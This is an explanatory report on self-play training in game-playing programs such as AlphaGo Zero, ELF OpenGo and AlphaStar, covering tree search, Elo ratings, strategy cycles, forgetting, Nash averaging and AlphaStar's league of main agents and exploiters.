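# Strategy cycles and regressions recorded in large self-play game systems

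## How self-play training works and how its progress is rated

Self-play trains a game-playing program on games against itself or its own earlier versions. It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Researchers at IBM used it in 1992 for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. It became widely known in 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that began with random moves and studied no human games. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and KataGo are similar open-source programs for Go, and Leela Chess Zero is one for chess. Self-play systems for video games include AlphaStar (StarCraft II), OpenAI Five (Dota 2) and DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents (a mode of the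 shooter Quake III Arena).

A program that plays itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so it never runs out of suitable practice. But self-play provides no outside standard. The program gets better at beating its recent self, which usually, but not always, makes it better at the game.

### The training loop

At the centre of each system is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In 2017 Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, described how AlphaGo Zero adjusts them:

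1. The best network so far plays both sides of 25,000 games.
2. The games enter a store of the most recent 500,000, from which the oldest drop out. For every position the store holds the board, the move probabilities that the program computed there, and the eventual winner.
3. A separate process draws 2,048 positions at random from the store and changes the parameters slightly, so that the network's outputs fit those records better. This is one training step.
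4. After every 1,000 steps the process saves a checkpoint, a copy of the network at that moment, which may then take over the playing.

All of this runs at the same time and has no natural end. The three-day run produced 4.9 million games and 700,000 training steps. The Leela Chess Zero project calls such a cycle a run, and LCZero's *What are networks and runs?* describes a run's networks as snapshots. By its account, no network is ever completely trained, and a run ends when the developers decide to stop it.

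The store keeps the network from learning too much from its most recent games. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report in *ELF OpenGo*, on Facebook's reconstruction of AlphaZero, that their store typically held games from more than 25 checkpoints. They also found that training suffered when far fewer than ten new games were added per training step. They suspected overfitting, in which the network fits particular games so closely that it judges new positions less well. Ten is not a general threshold, since AlphaGo Zero trained successfully with about seven games per step.

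Because the network generates its own training data, its errors can reinforce themselves. Early in ELF OpenGo's training, the network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the stored games became less varied. The developers countered this by training on equal numbers of Black wins and White wins.

To keep the quality of training games as high as possible, AlphaGo Zero used a new checkpoint to generate them only after it had won more than 55% of a 400-game match against the current best network. AlphaZero dropped this test and updated a single network continually instead of waiting for each iteration to finish (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). This can make learning much faster. When Tian and colleagues trained one small network under each scheme for twelve hours, the network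 from the AlphaZero scheme won 100 games to 0. That experiment measured early learning in small networks, so it doesn't show whether untested checkpoints lose strength more often late in a long run.

### Policy, value and tree search

The networks in Go and chess engines have two outputs. The policy output gives a probability to every move; in Go that makes 362 numbers, one for each point of the board and one for passing. The value output is a single forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Both are quick guesses. *Finding the Time to Think* (2026) explains in an introduction for non-specialists that the network alone is fast but "never actually checks".

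The checking is the job of Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations for each move of a training game. A simulation starts at the current position and follows, at every position already in the tree, the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, P is the move's policy probability, N is the number of simulations that have tried it, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. "Total visits" is the number of simulations that have tried any move from that position. When a simulation reaches a position outside the tree, the network evaluates it, and the result updates the average of every move that led there.

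For example, in a hypothetical position with 100 visits and c = 1.5, ELF OpenGo's setting, move A has a policy probability of 0.5, an average value of 0.10 and 80 visits, which gives it a score of about 0.19. Move B has a probability of 0.1 and an average value of 0.05, but the search has tried it three times, so it scores about 0.43 and the next simulation examines it. If B turns out badly, its average falls and the search returns to A. When the search ends, the program chooses a move based on how often the search visited each one.

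The search makes the program much stronger. On the Elo scale (explained below), the larger AlphaGo Zero network was rated 3,055 when it played its most probable move without searching, and 5,185 with five seconds of search.

Training turns this gap into a lesson. Each step reduces an error with two main parts:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part compares the value output v with the actual result z. The second compares the policy output p with π, the move probabilities produced by the search, and shrinks as p approaches π. A small extra term discourages very large parameters. The network learns to guess immediately what the search took 1,600 simulations to find, so the next search starts from better guesses.

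The program learns only from positions that occur in its own games. To widen the range of positions, AlphaGo Zero chooses each of the first 30 moves of a training game at random, with probability proportional to the number of times the search visited the move. It also adds noise to the policy probabilities at the start of every search, so that the search may try any move but can still reject bad ones.

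### Agents that act without search

The video-game agents have no such procedure for looking ahead. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) notes that AlphaStar lacks one and that its network had to learn some form of planning by itself. Search would also have been difficult in StarCraft II because part of the opponent's army is out of sight and there are so many possible actions at each step. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate about 10²⁶ in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. AlphaStar's network first learned to imitate human players from recorded games, then improved by reinforcement learning, and its policy output selects each action directly.

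OpenAI Five works on the same principle. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it draws an action from its policy output on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 decisions in a 45-minute game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. The Capture the Flag agents see only the screen pixels and their game points, and they act through a simulated gamepad. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) stresses that the agents have no model of the environment. Without one, a program cannot try out moves in advance. Jaderberg and colleagues trained 30 different agents together and drew teammates and opponents from that group, favoring players of similar skill.

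Agents without search still learn a value estimate, but they have no search result to use as a target for the policy. Broadly, training instead makes an action more probable if it led to a better result than the value estimate predicted, and less probable if the result was worse. In a Go engine, search can catch some of the network's misjudgements during the game. An agent without search plays whatever its parameters currently produce, so a lost ability should show more directly in its play.

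### The learning rate

A training step computes, for each parameter, the direction of change that would reduce the error on the sampled positions. The learning rate sets how far the parameter moves in that direction. A high rate saves time at the start, when nearly everything in the network needs to change. But each sample is small, so the computed direction is slightly wrong, and at a high rate these inaccuracies keep the parameters from settling at good values. Developers therefore start with a high rate and cut it in stages, usually tenfold. AlphaGo Zero's rate was 0.01 for the first 400,000 steps, 0.001 for the next 200,000 and 0.0001 after that. AlphaZero's started at 0.2 and was cut three times, to 0.0002.

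Lowering the learning rate only partly had the expected effect in ELF OpenGo. Tian and colleagues cut the rate tenfold after every 500,000 steps, but the swings in the network's strength did not get smaller. A further cut, to 0.00001, brought hardly any gain and made training less stable. One explanation they offer is specific to self-play. At a very low rate, successive checkpoints are nearly identical and play nearly identical games, so the stored games no longer vary enough for the network to learn from.

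### Elo ratings

To say whether a checkpoint is stronger than an earlier one, developers let them play and convert the results into Elo ratings, a scale that comes from human chess. Only the difference d between two ratings has a meaning. The stronger side's expected score, with a win as 1 and a draw as one half, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 gives 0.76. The stronger player should take roughly three quarters of the points. (The AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero papers print the formula with the number e, about 2.718, in place of 10. That would give only 62% at 200 points, and the AlphaGo Zero paper itself states 75%, so the version with 10 must be the intended one.)

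The formula also converts match scores into rating differences. ELF OpenGo's early model won 980 games and lost 18 against Leela Zero, a lead of about 700 points. Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018) that AlphaZero won 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero, a lead of about 78 points. AlphaGo Zero's promotion test required a score of 55%, which corresponds to a lead of only 35 points. In 400 games between two equal networks, the number of wins has a standard deviation of 10, so about one equal challenger in fifty would pass the test by luck.

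A rating applies to a network with a particular amount of thinking time. Doubling the number of simulations raised ELF OpenGo's rating by about 200 points without changing the network. In chess, frequent draws compress the rating scale. Ratings from games among a program's own versions also tend to be too high, so Silver and colleagues included AlphaGo's matches against human professionals when they calculated the final ratings. Self-play Elo, which adds up the differences between successive checkpoints, has other faults too. Any Elo rating also gives a player just one number. If A is rated above B and B above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C, but in some games that prediction is wrong.

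### Rock-paper-scissors and fictitious self-play

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an article published that October, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain why self-play can cycle. Suppose that an agent prefers to play rock. A new version, trained against it, switches to paper. The version after that switches to scissors, and the next one goes back to rock. Each version beats its predecessor, but the fourth is the same as the first. In this kind of training, which *InnateCoder* (2025) calls iterated best response, each version looks for the best reply to only the latest one. The agent cycles because it has stopped practising against opponents that it used to beat.

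In fictitious self-play, the learner looks for the best reply to an equally weighted mixture of all its past versions, so the tenth version meets each of the nine before it in one game out of nine. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to a procedure published by the mathematician George Brown in 1951, which Heinrich and colleagues adapted to learning agents in 2015.

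In rock-paper-scissors, version 1 again plays rock and version 2 plays paper. Version 3 faces rock half the time and paper half the time. Scissors would win half the games and lose half, while paper would win half and tie half, so version 3 also plays paper. The mixture is now one part rock and two parts paper, and scissors does as well against it as paper. If version 4 plays scissors, the best choice for version 5 is scissors again. As the history grows, each new version changes the mixture less, and the three shares approach one third each. That is the game's Nash equilibrium, the way of playing that no opponent can beat on average. Vinyals and colleagues note that the mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium in any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. This guarantee covers only the mixture, because the newest version alone still plays a single throw and loses to any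 opponent who knows which one.

A learner that plays all its past versions equally often spends many games on early versions that it beats easily, and *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that it learns little from them. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) describes variants of this method that favour recent versions. OpenAI Five played 80% of its games against its latest self and 20% against older versions. For StarCraft II, DeepMind found that even fictitious self-play was not enough to produce strong agents.

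AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used no past versions as opponents. Their store held games from many checkpoints, but the same version (or, in AlphaZero's case, nearly the same one) had played both sides of each game, so a new network never had to beat an old one to learn. This might do less harm in Go and chess because both players see the whole board and, in theory, each side has a best way to play that needs no randomness. Perfect players therefore could not fall into a cycle of strategies that each beat the last, though imperfect networks still could. Silver and colleagues wrote that AlphaGo Zero's learning progressed smoothly, without the oscillation or forgetting that earlier work had led them to expect. Their evidence was a rising Elo curve, which gives one number per checkpoint and so cannot by itself rule out a cycle among checkpoints.

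## Cycles, forgetting, faded behaviour and regression defined

In DeepMind's rock-paper-scissors example, forgetting and cycling occur together. But a program can also forget without cycling, and a tactic can disappear from its games even though the program has forgotten nothing. This report uses four terms to distinguish these events, and each requires its own evidence.

| Term | Definition | Evidence needed |
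|---|---|---|
| Strategy cycle | A sequence of strategies in which each beats the one before it and an early one beats a late one | Win rates for every link, including the one that closes the loop |
| Forgetting | Loss of an ability that an earlier checkpoint had and that is still useful | A test of that ability on both checkpoints |
| Faded behaviour | A tactic that became common in training and then rare, whether or not the program lost the ability to use or answer it | Counts of the tactic over time |
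| Regression | A measured drop in playing strength from an earlier checkpoint to a later one, whatever the cause | Results of both checkpoints against the same opponents |

To beat an opponent here means to score more than half the points over many games.

Suppose a StarCraft agent discovers the rush, an attack with a few cheap units in the first minutes. It wins this way until its opponents learn to defend, and then the rush disappears from the games. The rush is now a faded behaviour, but the agent has not necessarily forgotten it. A tester could find out only by giving the agent an opponent that doesn't defend.

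Once agents stop rushing, no training game depends on the defence against a rush, but the network's parameters keep changing for other reasons. If a later version can no longer hold off a rush, it has forgotten the defence. This counts as forgetting because the attack is still legal and would win again. If each version in a sequence beat the one before it, but the old rushing version at the start now beats the newest, the sequence is a cycle. Until the rush returns, a graph of how often agents use it looks the same whether or not the defence has survived, so the graph alone cannot establish forgetting or a cycle.

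The definition of forgetting covers only abilities that are "still useful", and usefulness depends on the opponent and the position. A defence against an attack that no current opponent uses has no value in self-play, though it may matter a great deal against a human who tries that attack. A program may also have learned to avoid the positions in which it needed the old skill, in which case losing the skill does little harm. Anyone who reports forgetting therefore has to name an opponent or a position in which the missing ability matters.

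A regression can occur without a cycle. If a bug corrupts the training data and the next checkpoint does worse against both the previous two checkpoints and every outside program, the versions can still be ranked consistently, with the newest below those two. A chess engine can also forget without regressing, if it gets worse at one rare endgame while its openings and middlegames improve and its rating rises. Only test positions from that endgame would reveal the loss.

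An agent described as "weaker against everyone" has only been shown to be weaker against the opponents in the test. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that an agent which appears inferior to another may belong to a cycle that the testers have only partly observed. In a test with only rock and paper, for example, rock looks like the worse strategy, and the results don't reveal that scissors, which rock beats, is missing.

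### A payoff table with a cycle

Take three successive checkpoints, A, B and C, with these win rates:

| | against A | against B | against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40% | 60% |
| B | 60% | – | 40% |
| C | 40% | 60% | – |

Checkpoint B beats its predecessor A, and C beats B but loses to A, so the three form a cycle and none is the best. A win rate of 60% in each matchup corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(0.6/0.4), or about 70 Elo points. Self-play Elo adds up the leads of successive checkpoints, so it puts B 70 points above A and C 141 points above A. If the next version plays exactly like A, it beats C and is rated 211 points above the original A, although it is no stronger. A second cycle would raise the rating to 423.

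The table does not show that training returns to A. Three checkpoints can form a cycle while later versions adopt a new strategy and beat all of them. To show that training itself cycles, one would also need evidence that an old strategy came back.

Cycles can also contain many more than three strategies, with gradual changes between them. In the disc game, an artificial example used by Balduzzi and colleagues, agents are points in a disc. Those on the rim are like positions of a clock hand. Each beats every position up to half a turn behind it and loses to those up to half a turn ahead. A learner that moves forward in small steps beats its previous version each time, but once it has gone more than half a turn, it loses to the agent it started as. Self-play relies on local improvements adding up to a general one, which never happens in this game.

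Self-play Elo can be too high even without a cycle. If one result in the table is changed so that C also beats A 60% of the time, the order is clear, with C first and A last. Adding B's lead over A to C's lead over B still puts C 141 points ahead of A, but their direct match gives a lead of 70. A developer who compared only every second checkpoint would have reported 70.

Tian and colleagues saw this effect in ELF OpenGo. Their rating curve rose higher when they made comparisons every 25,000 training steps than when they made them every 50,000. They attribute the difference to the nonlinear form of the Elo formula. That can't be the whole explanation, because if the results followed the formula exactly, the rating leads would add up and the spacing would make no difference. Either the successive gains did not add up, or sampling error played a part.

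Vargo, a Leela Zero user, measured the inflation directly in *LZ's progression*, a thread on a Go forum. Leela Zero used the same 55% promotion test as AlphaGo Zero. If each promoted network truly wins 55% of its games against the one before, a network should win 88% against the one ten promotions earlier, an advantage of about 350 Elo. Vargo had network 212 play network 202, and it won 32 of 50 games, or 64%, an advantage of 100 Elo. The margin of error on 50 games is wide, but it does not include 88%.

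The forum members disagreed about the reason. One member, moha, thought most of the gap came from networks that had passed their promotion matches partly by luck. Bill Spight pointed out that Go requires many separate skills. He suggested that if B improves on A in one skill and C improves on B by as much in an unrelated skill, C's progress over A is √2 units rather than two, like the diagonal of a square. Ten steps of 35 points in ten unrelated skills would then add up to √10 × 35, or about 110 points, which predicts a score of 65%. That is very close to the result, but the right amount of luck would produce the same score, so it doesn't settle the argument.

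### Splitting a table into two parts

Balduzzi and colleagues proved in 2019 that the results of any symmetric two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss are the sum of two parts. One is transitive, meaning that ratings explain it, and the other is cyclic. For a finite payoff table, an earlier paper by some of the same researchers gives the recipe (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*). First convert each win rate p into log-odds, which are zero for an even match and equal and opposite for the two players:

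a(i, j) = ln( p(i, j) / (1 − p(i, j)) )

Then average each player's row, counting the match against itself as zero, and call the result r(i). The transitive part of the result between i and j is the difference of their averages, and the cyclic part is whatever remains:

a(i, j) = [ r(i) − r(j) ] + c(i, j)

In the table with the cycle, every row contains +0.405, −0.405 and 0, so every row averages zero. The transitive part is therefore zero, and the whole table is cyclic. Ordinary Elo ratings, fitted to all the results at once, would rate A, B and C equally. The 211 points came from adding the links one after another.

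In the altered table, where C beats both others, the averages are −0.27, 0 and +0.27, which correspond to −47, 0 and +47 Elo points. The transitive part gives C a lead of 94 points over A, but C's lead in their match was only 70. The cyclic part is the remainder, about 23 points on each link, and it favours B over A, C over B, and A over C. So a table can have a cyclic part even if no version in it loses to an earlier one. A strategy cycle also requires the cyclic part to outweigh the transitive part on at least one link and reverse the winner.

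One can also check a table without computing averages by adding up the log-odds around every group of three players. Elo ratings can reproduce the table exactly only if every sum is zero. For A, B and C the sum is 1.22, or 211 Elo points, which equals the false progress from one trip round the circle.

Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle in the published results of AlphaGo. A variant that used the value network won 70% of its games against a variant that used the policy network. The policy variant won every game against Zen, another Go program, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value variant. Elo ratings fitted to these and five other programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. When the researchers gave each program two extra numbers to describe the cyclic part of the results, the predicted favourite was right in all three. Extra numbers improve the fit to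 almost any table, so this improvement is weaker evidence than the cycle itself. However, the three programs were built differently and were not successive checkpoints of one training run.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Elo* that a rating can misrank players even when there are no cycles. Suppose that player 1 beats both player 2 and player 3 in 55% of games, while player 2 beats player 3 in 95%. Player 2 collects an average of 1.40 points from one game against each rival and player 1 only 1.10, so Elo ranks player 2 first, although player 1 beats both rivals more often than not. Row averages make the same mistake. If player 1 were the newer checkpoint, its developers would see a regression on their graph even though the new version beats the old one. Bertrand and colleagues propose giving each player a second number, its consistency, which sets how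 reliably it turns a difference in strength into wins.

### Nash averaging

Another weakness of averages is that they depend on which players are included. This matters for self-play because training saves many nearly identical checkpoints. Adding a duplicate of C to the cyclic table gives A two opponents it beats and B two it loses to. The averages then put A about 35 Elo points ahead of B, although B still beats A 60% of the time.

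Balduzzi and colleagues designed Nash averaging in 2018 to remove this effect. The method defines a second game on the payoff table, in which two players each choose a mixture of checkpoints and receive the average log-odds of their mixture against the other's. It finds the Nash equilibrium of this game or, if there are several, the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Each checkpoint's rating is its average log-odds against the equilibrium mixture.

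No rating can be higher than zero, and every checkpoint with a share in the mixture gets exactly zero. If one version beats all the others, it makes up the whole mixture, and the rest get negative ratings that depend on how badly they lose to it. A, B and C each make up a third of the mixture, so all three are rated zero. If C is duplicated, the two copies split its third and the ratings stay the same.

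*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) still lists the method beside Elo among the ways to compare AI agents, and Tian and colleagues used it to find a loss of skill in ELF OpenGo that did not show up in self-play Elo. In the simulated football study *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), the method picked three of ten teams as reference opponents. The first won or drew 59.7% of its games against the second, which won or drew 71.1% against the third, and the researchers describe the three as non-transitive. However, rates of this kind do not prove a cycle, because a team can win or draw most of its games and still lose more often than it wins.

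The method has limitations, some of which its inventors acknowledge. It is only as good as the choice of agents in the table. A tiny change in the results can also shift the mixture abruptly. In one of the inventors' three-player examples, such a change lowers the second player's rating from zero to about −1.5, and its chance against the mixture from 50% to 18%. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that when agents are tested on a set of tasks, the method may rate them on just a few and gives the tester no way to give important tasks more weight. With checkpoints in place of tasks, a rating may likewise depend on two or three opponents.

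### Where cycles lie in real games

Rock-paper-scissors and the disc game are artificial. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes a general picture of the games that people play for enjoyment. It represents a game's strategies as a spinning top, with strength as the vertical axis and the width at each height showing the amount of cyclic play among strategies of that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, wide in the middle, where many styles counter one another, and narrow again near perfect play.

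Part of their support is a proof that enormous cycles exist. The proof uses strategies that first identify themselves through a code of harmless moves. Each one reads its opponent's code, looks up in a prearranged table which of them should win, and plays to win or lose accordingly. Such strategies can produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a cycle through all of them. The number of possible strategies depends on how much information the players can exchange before the result is fixed. Tic-Tac-Toe allows 47. In Go, each player can place stones on one half of the board in any order, which is enough to encode about 1,000 bits and gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof reveals little about training, though, because programs that train to win have no reason to lose on purpose. Czarnecki and colleagues call these strategies weak and doubt that a human would ever play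 them.

Their experiments used eight small board games, including Connect Four, Tic-Tac-Toe and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards, with about 1,000 agents for each game. The agents were search programs that differed in search depth or number of simulations and in their random choices, and some tried to lose. After filling in the payoff table, the researchers sorted the agents with a procedure called Nash clustering. It finds the Nash mixture of all the agents, removes the agents in that mixture as the first cluster, and repeats the process with those that remain. A cluster's place in this order indicates strength, and its size indicates the amount of cyclic play. In all eight games, the largest clusters were in the middle of the order.

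For the ninth game, StarCraft II, the researchers used the results of 900 agents from AlphaStar's training. The shape was similar, but for a different reason. The bottom was narrow because the early agents lost to nearly all the others, as later agents had trained to beat them. The researchers caution that the figure describes AlphaStar's training rather than StarCraft itself.

They also simulated learning on these tables. Each population started with the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced its oldest member with an agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled in every game. Populations above a certain size, which varied by game, almost always reached the strongest agent. The simulation is pessimistic because it always chose the weakest agent that met the condition, and a real learner may well find a better one.

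### Human chess and Xiangqi

Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, looked for the same shape in over a billion games from two online chess servers. They divided the players into narrow rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, then computed the clusters and counted the cycles of three bands. Both measures peaked between ratings of 1300 and 1700, where most players also are. The researchers suggest that players get stuck at this level because they meet so many styles that counter their own.

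The method makes that conclusion doubtful. A rating band mixes thousands of players with different styles, so a cycle among three bands does not show that three styles counter one another. Neighbouring bands are nearly equal in strength, so chance can decide which one comes out ahead, and the cycle count treats a score of 50.1% the same as a lopsided win. Where two bands had never met, the researchers filled in the result predicted by the Elo formula, which allows no cycles. Such gaps should be most common at the top and bottom of the rating range, where there are few players. Chance results between neighbouring bands and filled-in results at the extremes could produce at least part of the peak, even if chess players had no tendency to form cycles.

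Bertrand and colleagues compared individuals rather than the bands, using 4.7 million games by strong players on Lichess, one of the two servers. When they kept only pairs who had played each other more than 80 times, the main component of the table became fully transitive. This fits the narrow upper part of the spinning top, and it suggests that some of the apparent cycles in sparser data are noise.

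Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *JiangJun*, applied the rating-band method to more than 10,000 human games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) and again found the largest clusters at middling ratings. The same objections apply, and there are far fewer games to fill the table. More relevant to self-play, they also trained an AlphaZero-style program and found three checkpoints that beat one another in a circle, by 62%, 54% and 63%. (The paper names the same two checkpoints for the first and third results, but the third must belong to the remaining pair.) Converted to Elo, the three results add up to about 205 points, nearly the same as in the invented table above.

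Xiangqi has no hidden information and the program used tree search, so if the result holds, neither perfect information nor tree search rules out cycles. The cycle depends on one checkpoint's 54% score against another. Li and colleagues played at least 100 games per pair. If two equally strong networks played 100 games without draws, a given one of them would score 54% or more about a quarter of the time. If the checkpoint that scored 54% would actually lose to the other more often than it wins, the three checkpoints have a clear order and there is no cycle.

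### What the spinning top predicts for very strong programs

If the hypothesis is right, cycles should become rarer as a program approaches perfect play. Czarnecki and colleagues therefore conclude that a system that starts high on the spinning top, because it has a search procedure or has learned from human games, avoids the wide middle and needs fewer different opponents. AlphaGo Zero's smooth progress with a single opponent would fit this, as would AlphaStar's need for many. But the paper's diagram of where each famous system lies on the top is not independent evidence, because Czarnecki and colleagues inferred the positions from the developers' training methods by assuming the hypothesis holds.

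It is also hard to say how high on the top a "very strong" player sits. On a 3×3 board, a deep search comes close to perfect play, so the experiments could reach the tip. On a full Go board, a program may beat every human and still be far from the tip. ELF OpenGo's final model still grew much stronger with more simulations, so it was not close to perfect play. Nobody knows how wide the top is at the level such programs reach.

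The amount of cyclic play matters only relative to the progress between checkpoints. Early in training, a new version may be hundreds of points stronger than the last, so a cyclic component of 20 points doesn't change which one wins. Late in training, when the gains may be only five points, the same 20 points can decide the winner. Cycles among neighbouring checkpoints might therefore become more common towards the end of a run, even while the amount of cyclic play shrinks. These cycles would be small and hard to tell from noise.

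The prediction should also depend on the game. In Colonel Blotto, where two players secretly distribute troops over several battlefields, Czarnecki and colleagues found that the clusters kept growing with strength, because any fixed distribution has a counter and the best players must vary theirs. They found a similar result in a simplified form of poker. They set both aside as games for theorists, but StarCraft also hides part of each player's plans from the other. When Bertrand and colleagues examined 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games, the table looked less transitive than the one for chess, even after dropping every pair of players with 200 games or fewer.

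## Strategy cycles in AlphaStar and later systems

Strategy cycles can easily arise in StarCraft II because nearly every army has another that beats it. Each player chooses one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), gathers resources with workers and uses them to build an army, mostly out of the opponent's sight. DeepMind designed AlphaStar's training to address the risk that agents would keep cycling through the same strategies. It also had saved versions of the agents play one another often enough to count the cycles, so its argument about them can be compared with data.

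### Rushes in the January 2019 league

DeepMind announced AlphaStar in January 2019, after it had beaten two professional players, TLO and MaNa, by five games to none each. This version played only Protoss against Protoss on a single map. DeepMind trained it in a league, a growing collection of agents that played against one another for 14 days. New agents branched off from existing ones, and frozen copies of the existing agents stayed in the league as opponents. Each agent had its own objective, such as beating a particular rival, or beating many rivals while building more of a certain unit.

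DeepMind reports that the league favoured risky, very quick attacks early in training. Some agents rushed with Photon Cannons, which are armed towers, and others with Dark Templars, which are invisible to an opponent without detectors. The agents discarded both rushes as training progressed. Some later agents built up their economy with more workers than usual, and others sacrificed two Oracles, which are flying raiders, to disrupt the opponent's workers.

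The two rushes faded from use, which DeepMind compares to how human players have found answers to once-popular strategies since StarCraft's release. The Nash mixture of the league gave most weight to the newest agents, which fits that explanation better than a cycle. DeepMind does not report that the rushes came back, as they would in a cycle, or that late agents had lost the ability to stop them, which would be forgetting.

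In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* (2023), Huang, Wu and colleagues reported that strong human players easily beat a later version of AlphaStar with cannon rushes. They cited games that DeepMind had released with its 2019 article on that version. DeepMind had trained the later agent in a new league, so these defeats are not evidence of what the January agents had retained. They would count as forgetting only if an earlier checkpoint from the new league had stopped the same rush.

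### Main agents and exploiters

The new league, described by Vinyals and colleagues, trained twelve agents at once for 44 days. Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. The league periodically added frozen copies of its agents as "players" and had almost 900 players by the end.

DeepMind wanted the main agents to be strong against every opponent. They play 35% of their games against the current main agents and 50% against past players of every kind. The remaining 15% are against past main exploiters and old main players that the agent can no longer beat. If there are no such opponents, these games are ordinary self-play. The league keeps a running payoff table to find these opponents, so it can detect forgetting during training, but the article does not say how often it found any.

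To choose among past players, the league uses a method called prioritised fictitious self-play. Instead of an equal share of the games, each past player gets a share that depends on x, the learning agent's win rate against it:

share of player B = f(x for B) / (sum of f(x) over all candidates)

The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates games on the hardest opponents. The agent plays no games against players it always beats. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), gives the most weight to opponents near the agent's level, and the league uses it for main exploiters and for main agents that are struggling.

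Suppose that an agent beats three past players in 90%, 50% and 20% of games, and that p is 2. The shares are then:

| Rule | Player it beats 90% of the time | Player it beats 50% of the time | Player it beats 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| (1 − x)² | 1% | 28% | 71% |
| x(1 − x) | 18% | 50% | 32% |

The difference is greater in a large league. If the agent beats 99 players in 95% of games and one exploiter in 5%, equal shares give that exploiter 1% of the games, while the squared rule gives it 78%. An agent that maximises its average result loses little by ignoring a single opponent that always beats it, whereas the squared rule pushes it to improve its worst result.

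A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the main agents and plays only against them, though it can train against their older versions when it wins less than 20% of its games. Once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps, it adds a copy of itself to the league. It then resets to the parameters it had after imitating human players and starts again. League exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league. They add a copy once they beat every player in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps, and then have a 25% chance of being reset, while main agents are never reset.

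The resets are meant to produce variety. An exploiter that kept training after a success might only refine the same attack, but one that starts again from human-like play can find a different one. It can also bring back an attack that the main agents no longer use, so that they keep training to defend against it.

### Human data against disappearing strategies

An agent can also abandon a useful strategy before learning it properly, even if no opponent has refuted it. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will usually do worse the first time it builds aircraft, because it handles them badly. It then builds fewer aircraft and gets less practice with them, which makes them look even worse. In October 2019, DeepMind called this a vicious cycle, but it is not a strategy cycle, because it doesn't involve a series of strategies that beat one another.

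AlphaStar uses human games to prevent this. Its agents first learn to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. During reinforcement learning, they are penalized when their action probabilities move away from those of the imitating agent. The main agents also receive a summary of the strategy used in a human game, which Vinyals and colleagues call z. It lists the first 20 units and buildings, along with the units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. In part of their training, the agents earn extra reward for following z, so they keep using human openings.

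Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect with ablations, experiments that leave out one component at a time. An agent trained without human data reached an Elo rating of 149, on a scale where a bot that does nothing has zero. Imitation alone gave 936. Starting reinforcement learning from the imitating agent raised this only to 1,020, but adding the penalty raised it to 1,400 and adding z raised it to 1,540. Most of the benefit of reinforcement learning therefore depended on keeping the agent close to human play during training.

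### Which opponents worked best

Other ablations compared ways of choosing opponents. They used only main agents, playing Protoss against Protoss on one map.

| Training opponents | Elo | Worst result against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hard ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

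The last column is a proxy for forgetting. It shows the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions at each point in training, averaged over time. An average of 46% means that, at least some of the time, the agent trained by plain self-play lost to an earlier version more often than it won. That loss would have completed a cycle if every version in between had beaten the one before. The published figures do not include those results, so they suggest lost ability but do not establish a cycle. Taking the lowest of many estimates also exaggerates bad results, but this affects all four schemes and is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 20 percentage points.

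In the Elo column, however, the combined scheme was only 21 points stronger than plain self-play, which corresponds to an expected score of at most about 53%. Whatever plain self-play had forgotten made little difference against the test opponents, which were 17 agents trained to follow particular strategies, plus 20 main players and 20 league exploiters from early in the full league. Playing only past versions protected against bad results but left the agent hundreds of points weaker, presumably because so many of them were too easy to beat.

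The last column favours the three schemes with past versions, because they had practised against the opponents used there. The experiments also stopped after 10 billion steps, roughly a twentieth of a main agent's full training, and forgetting might matter more over a longer run.

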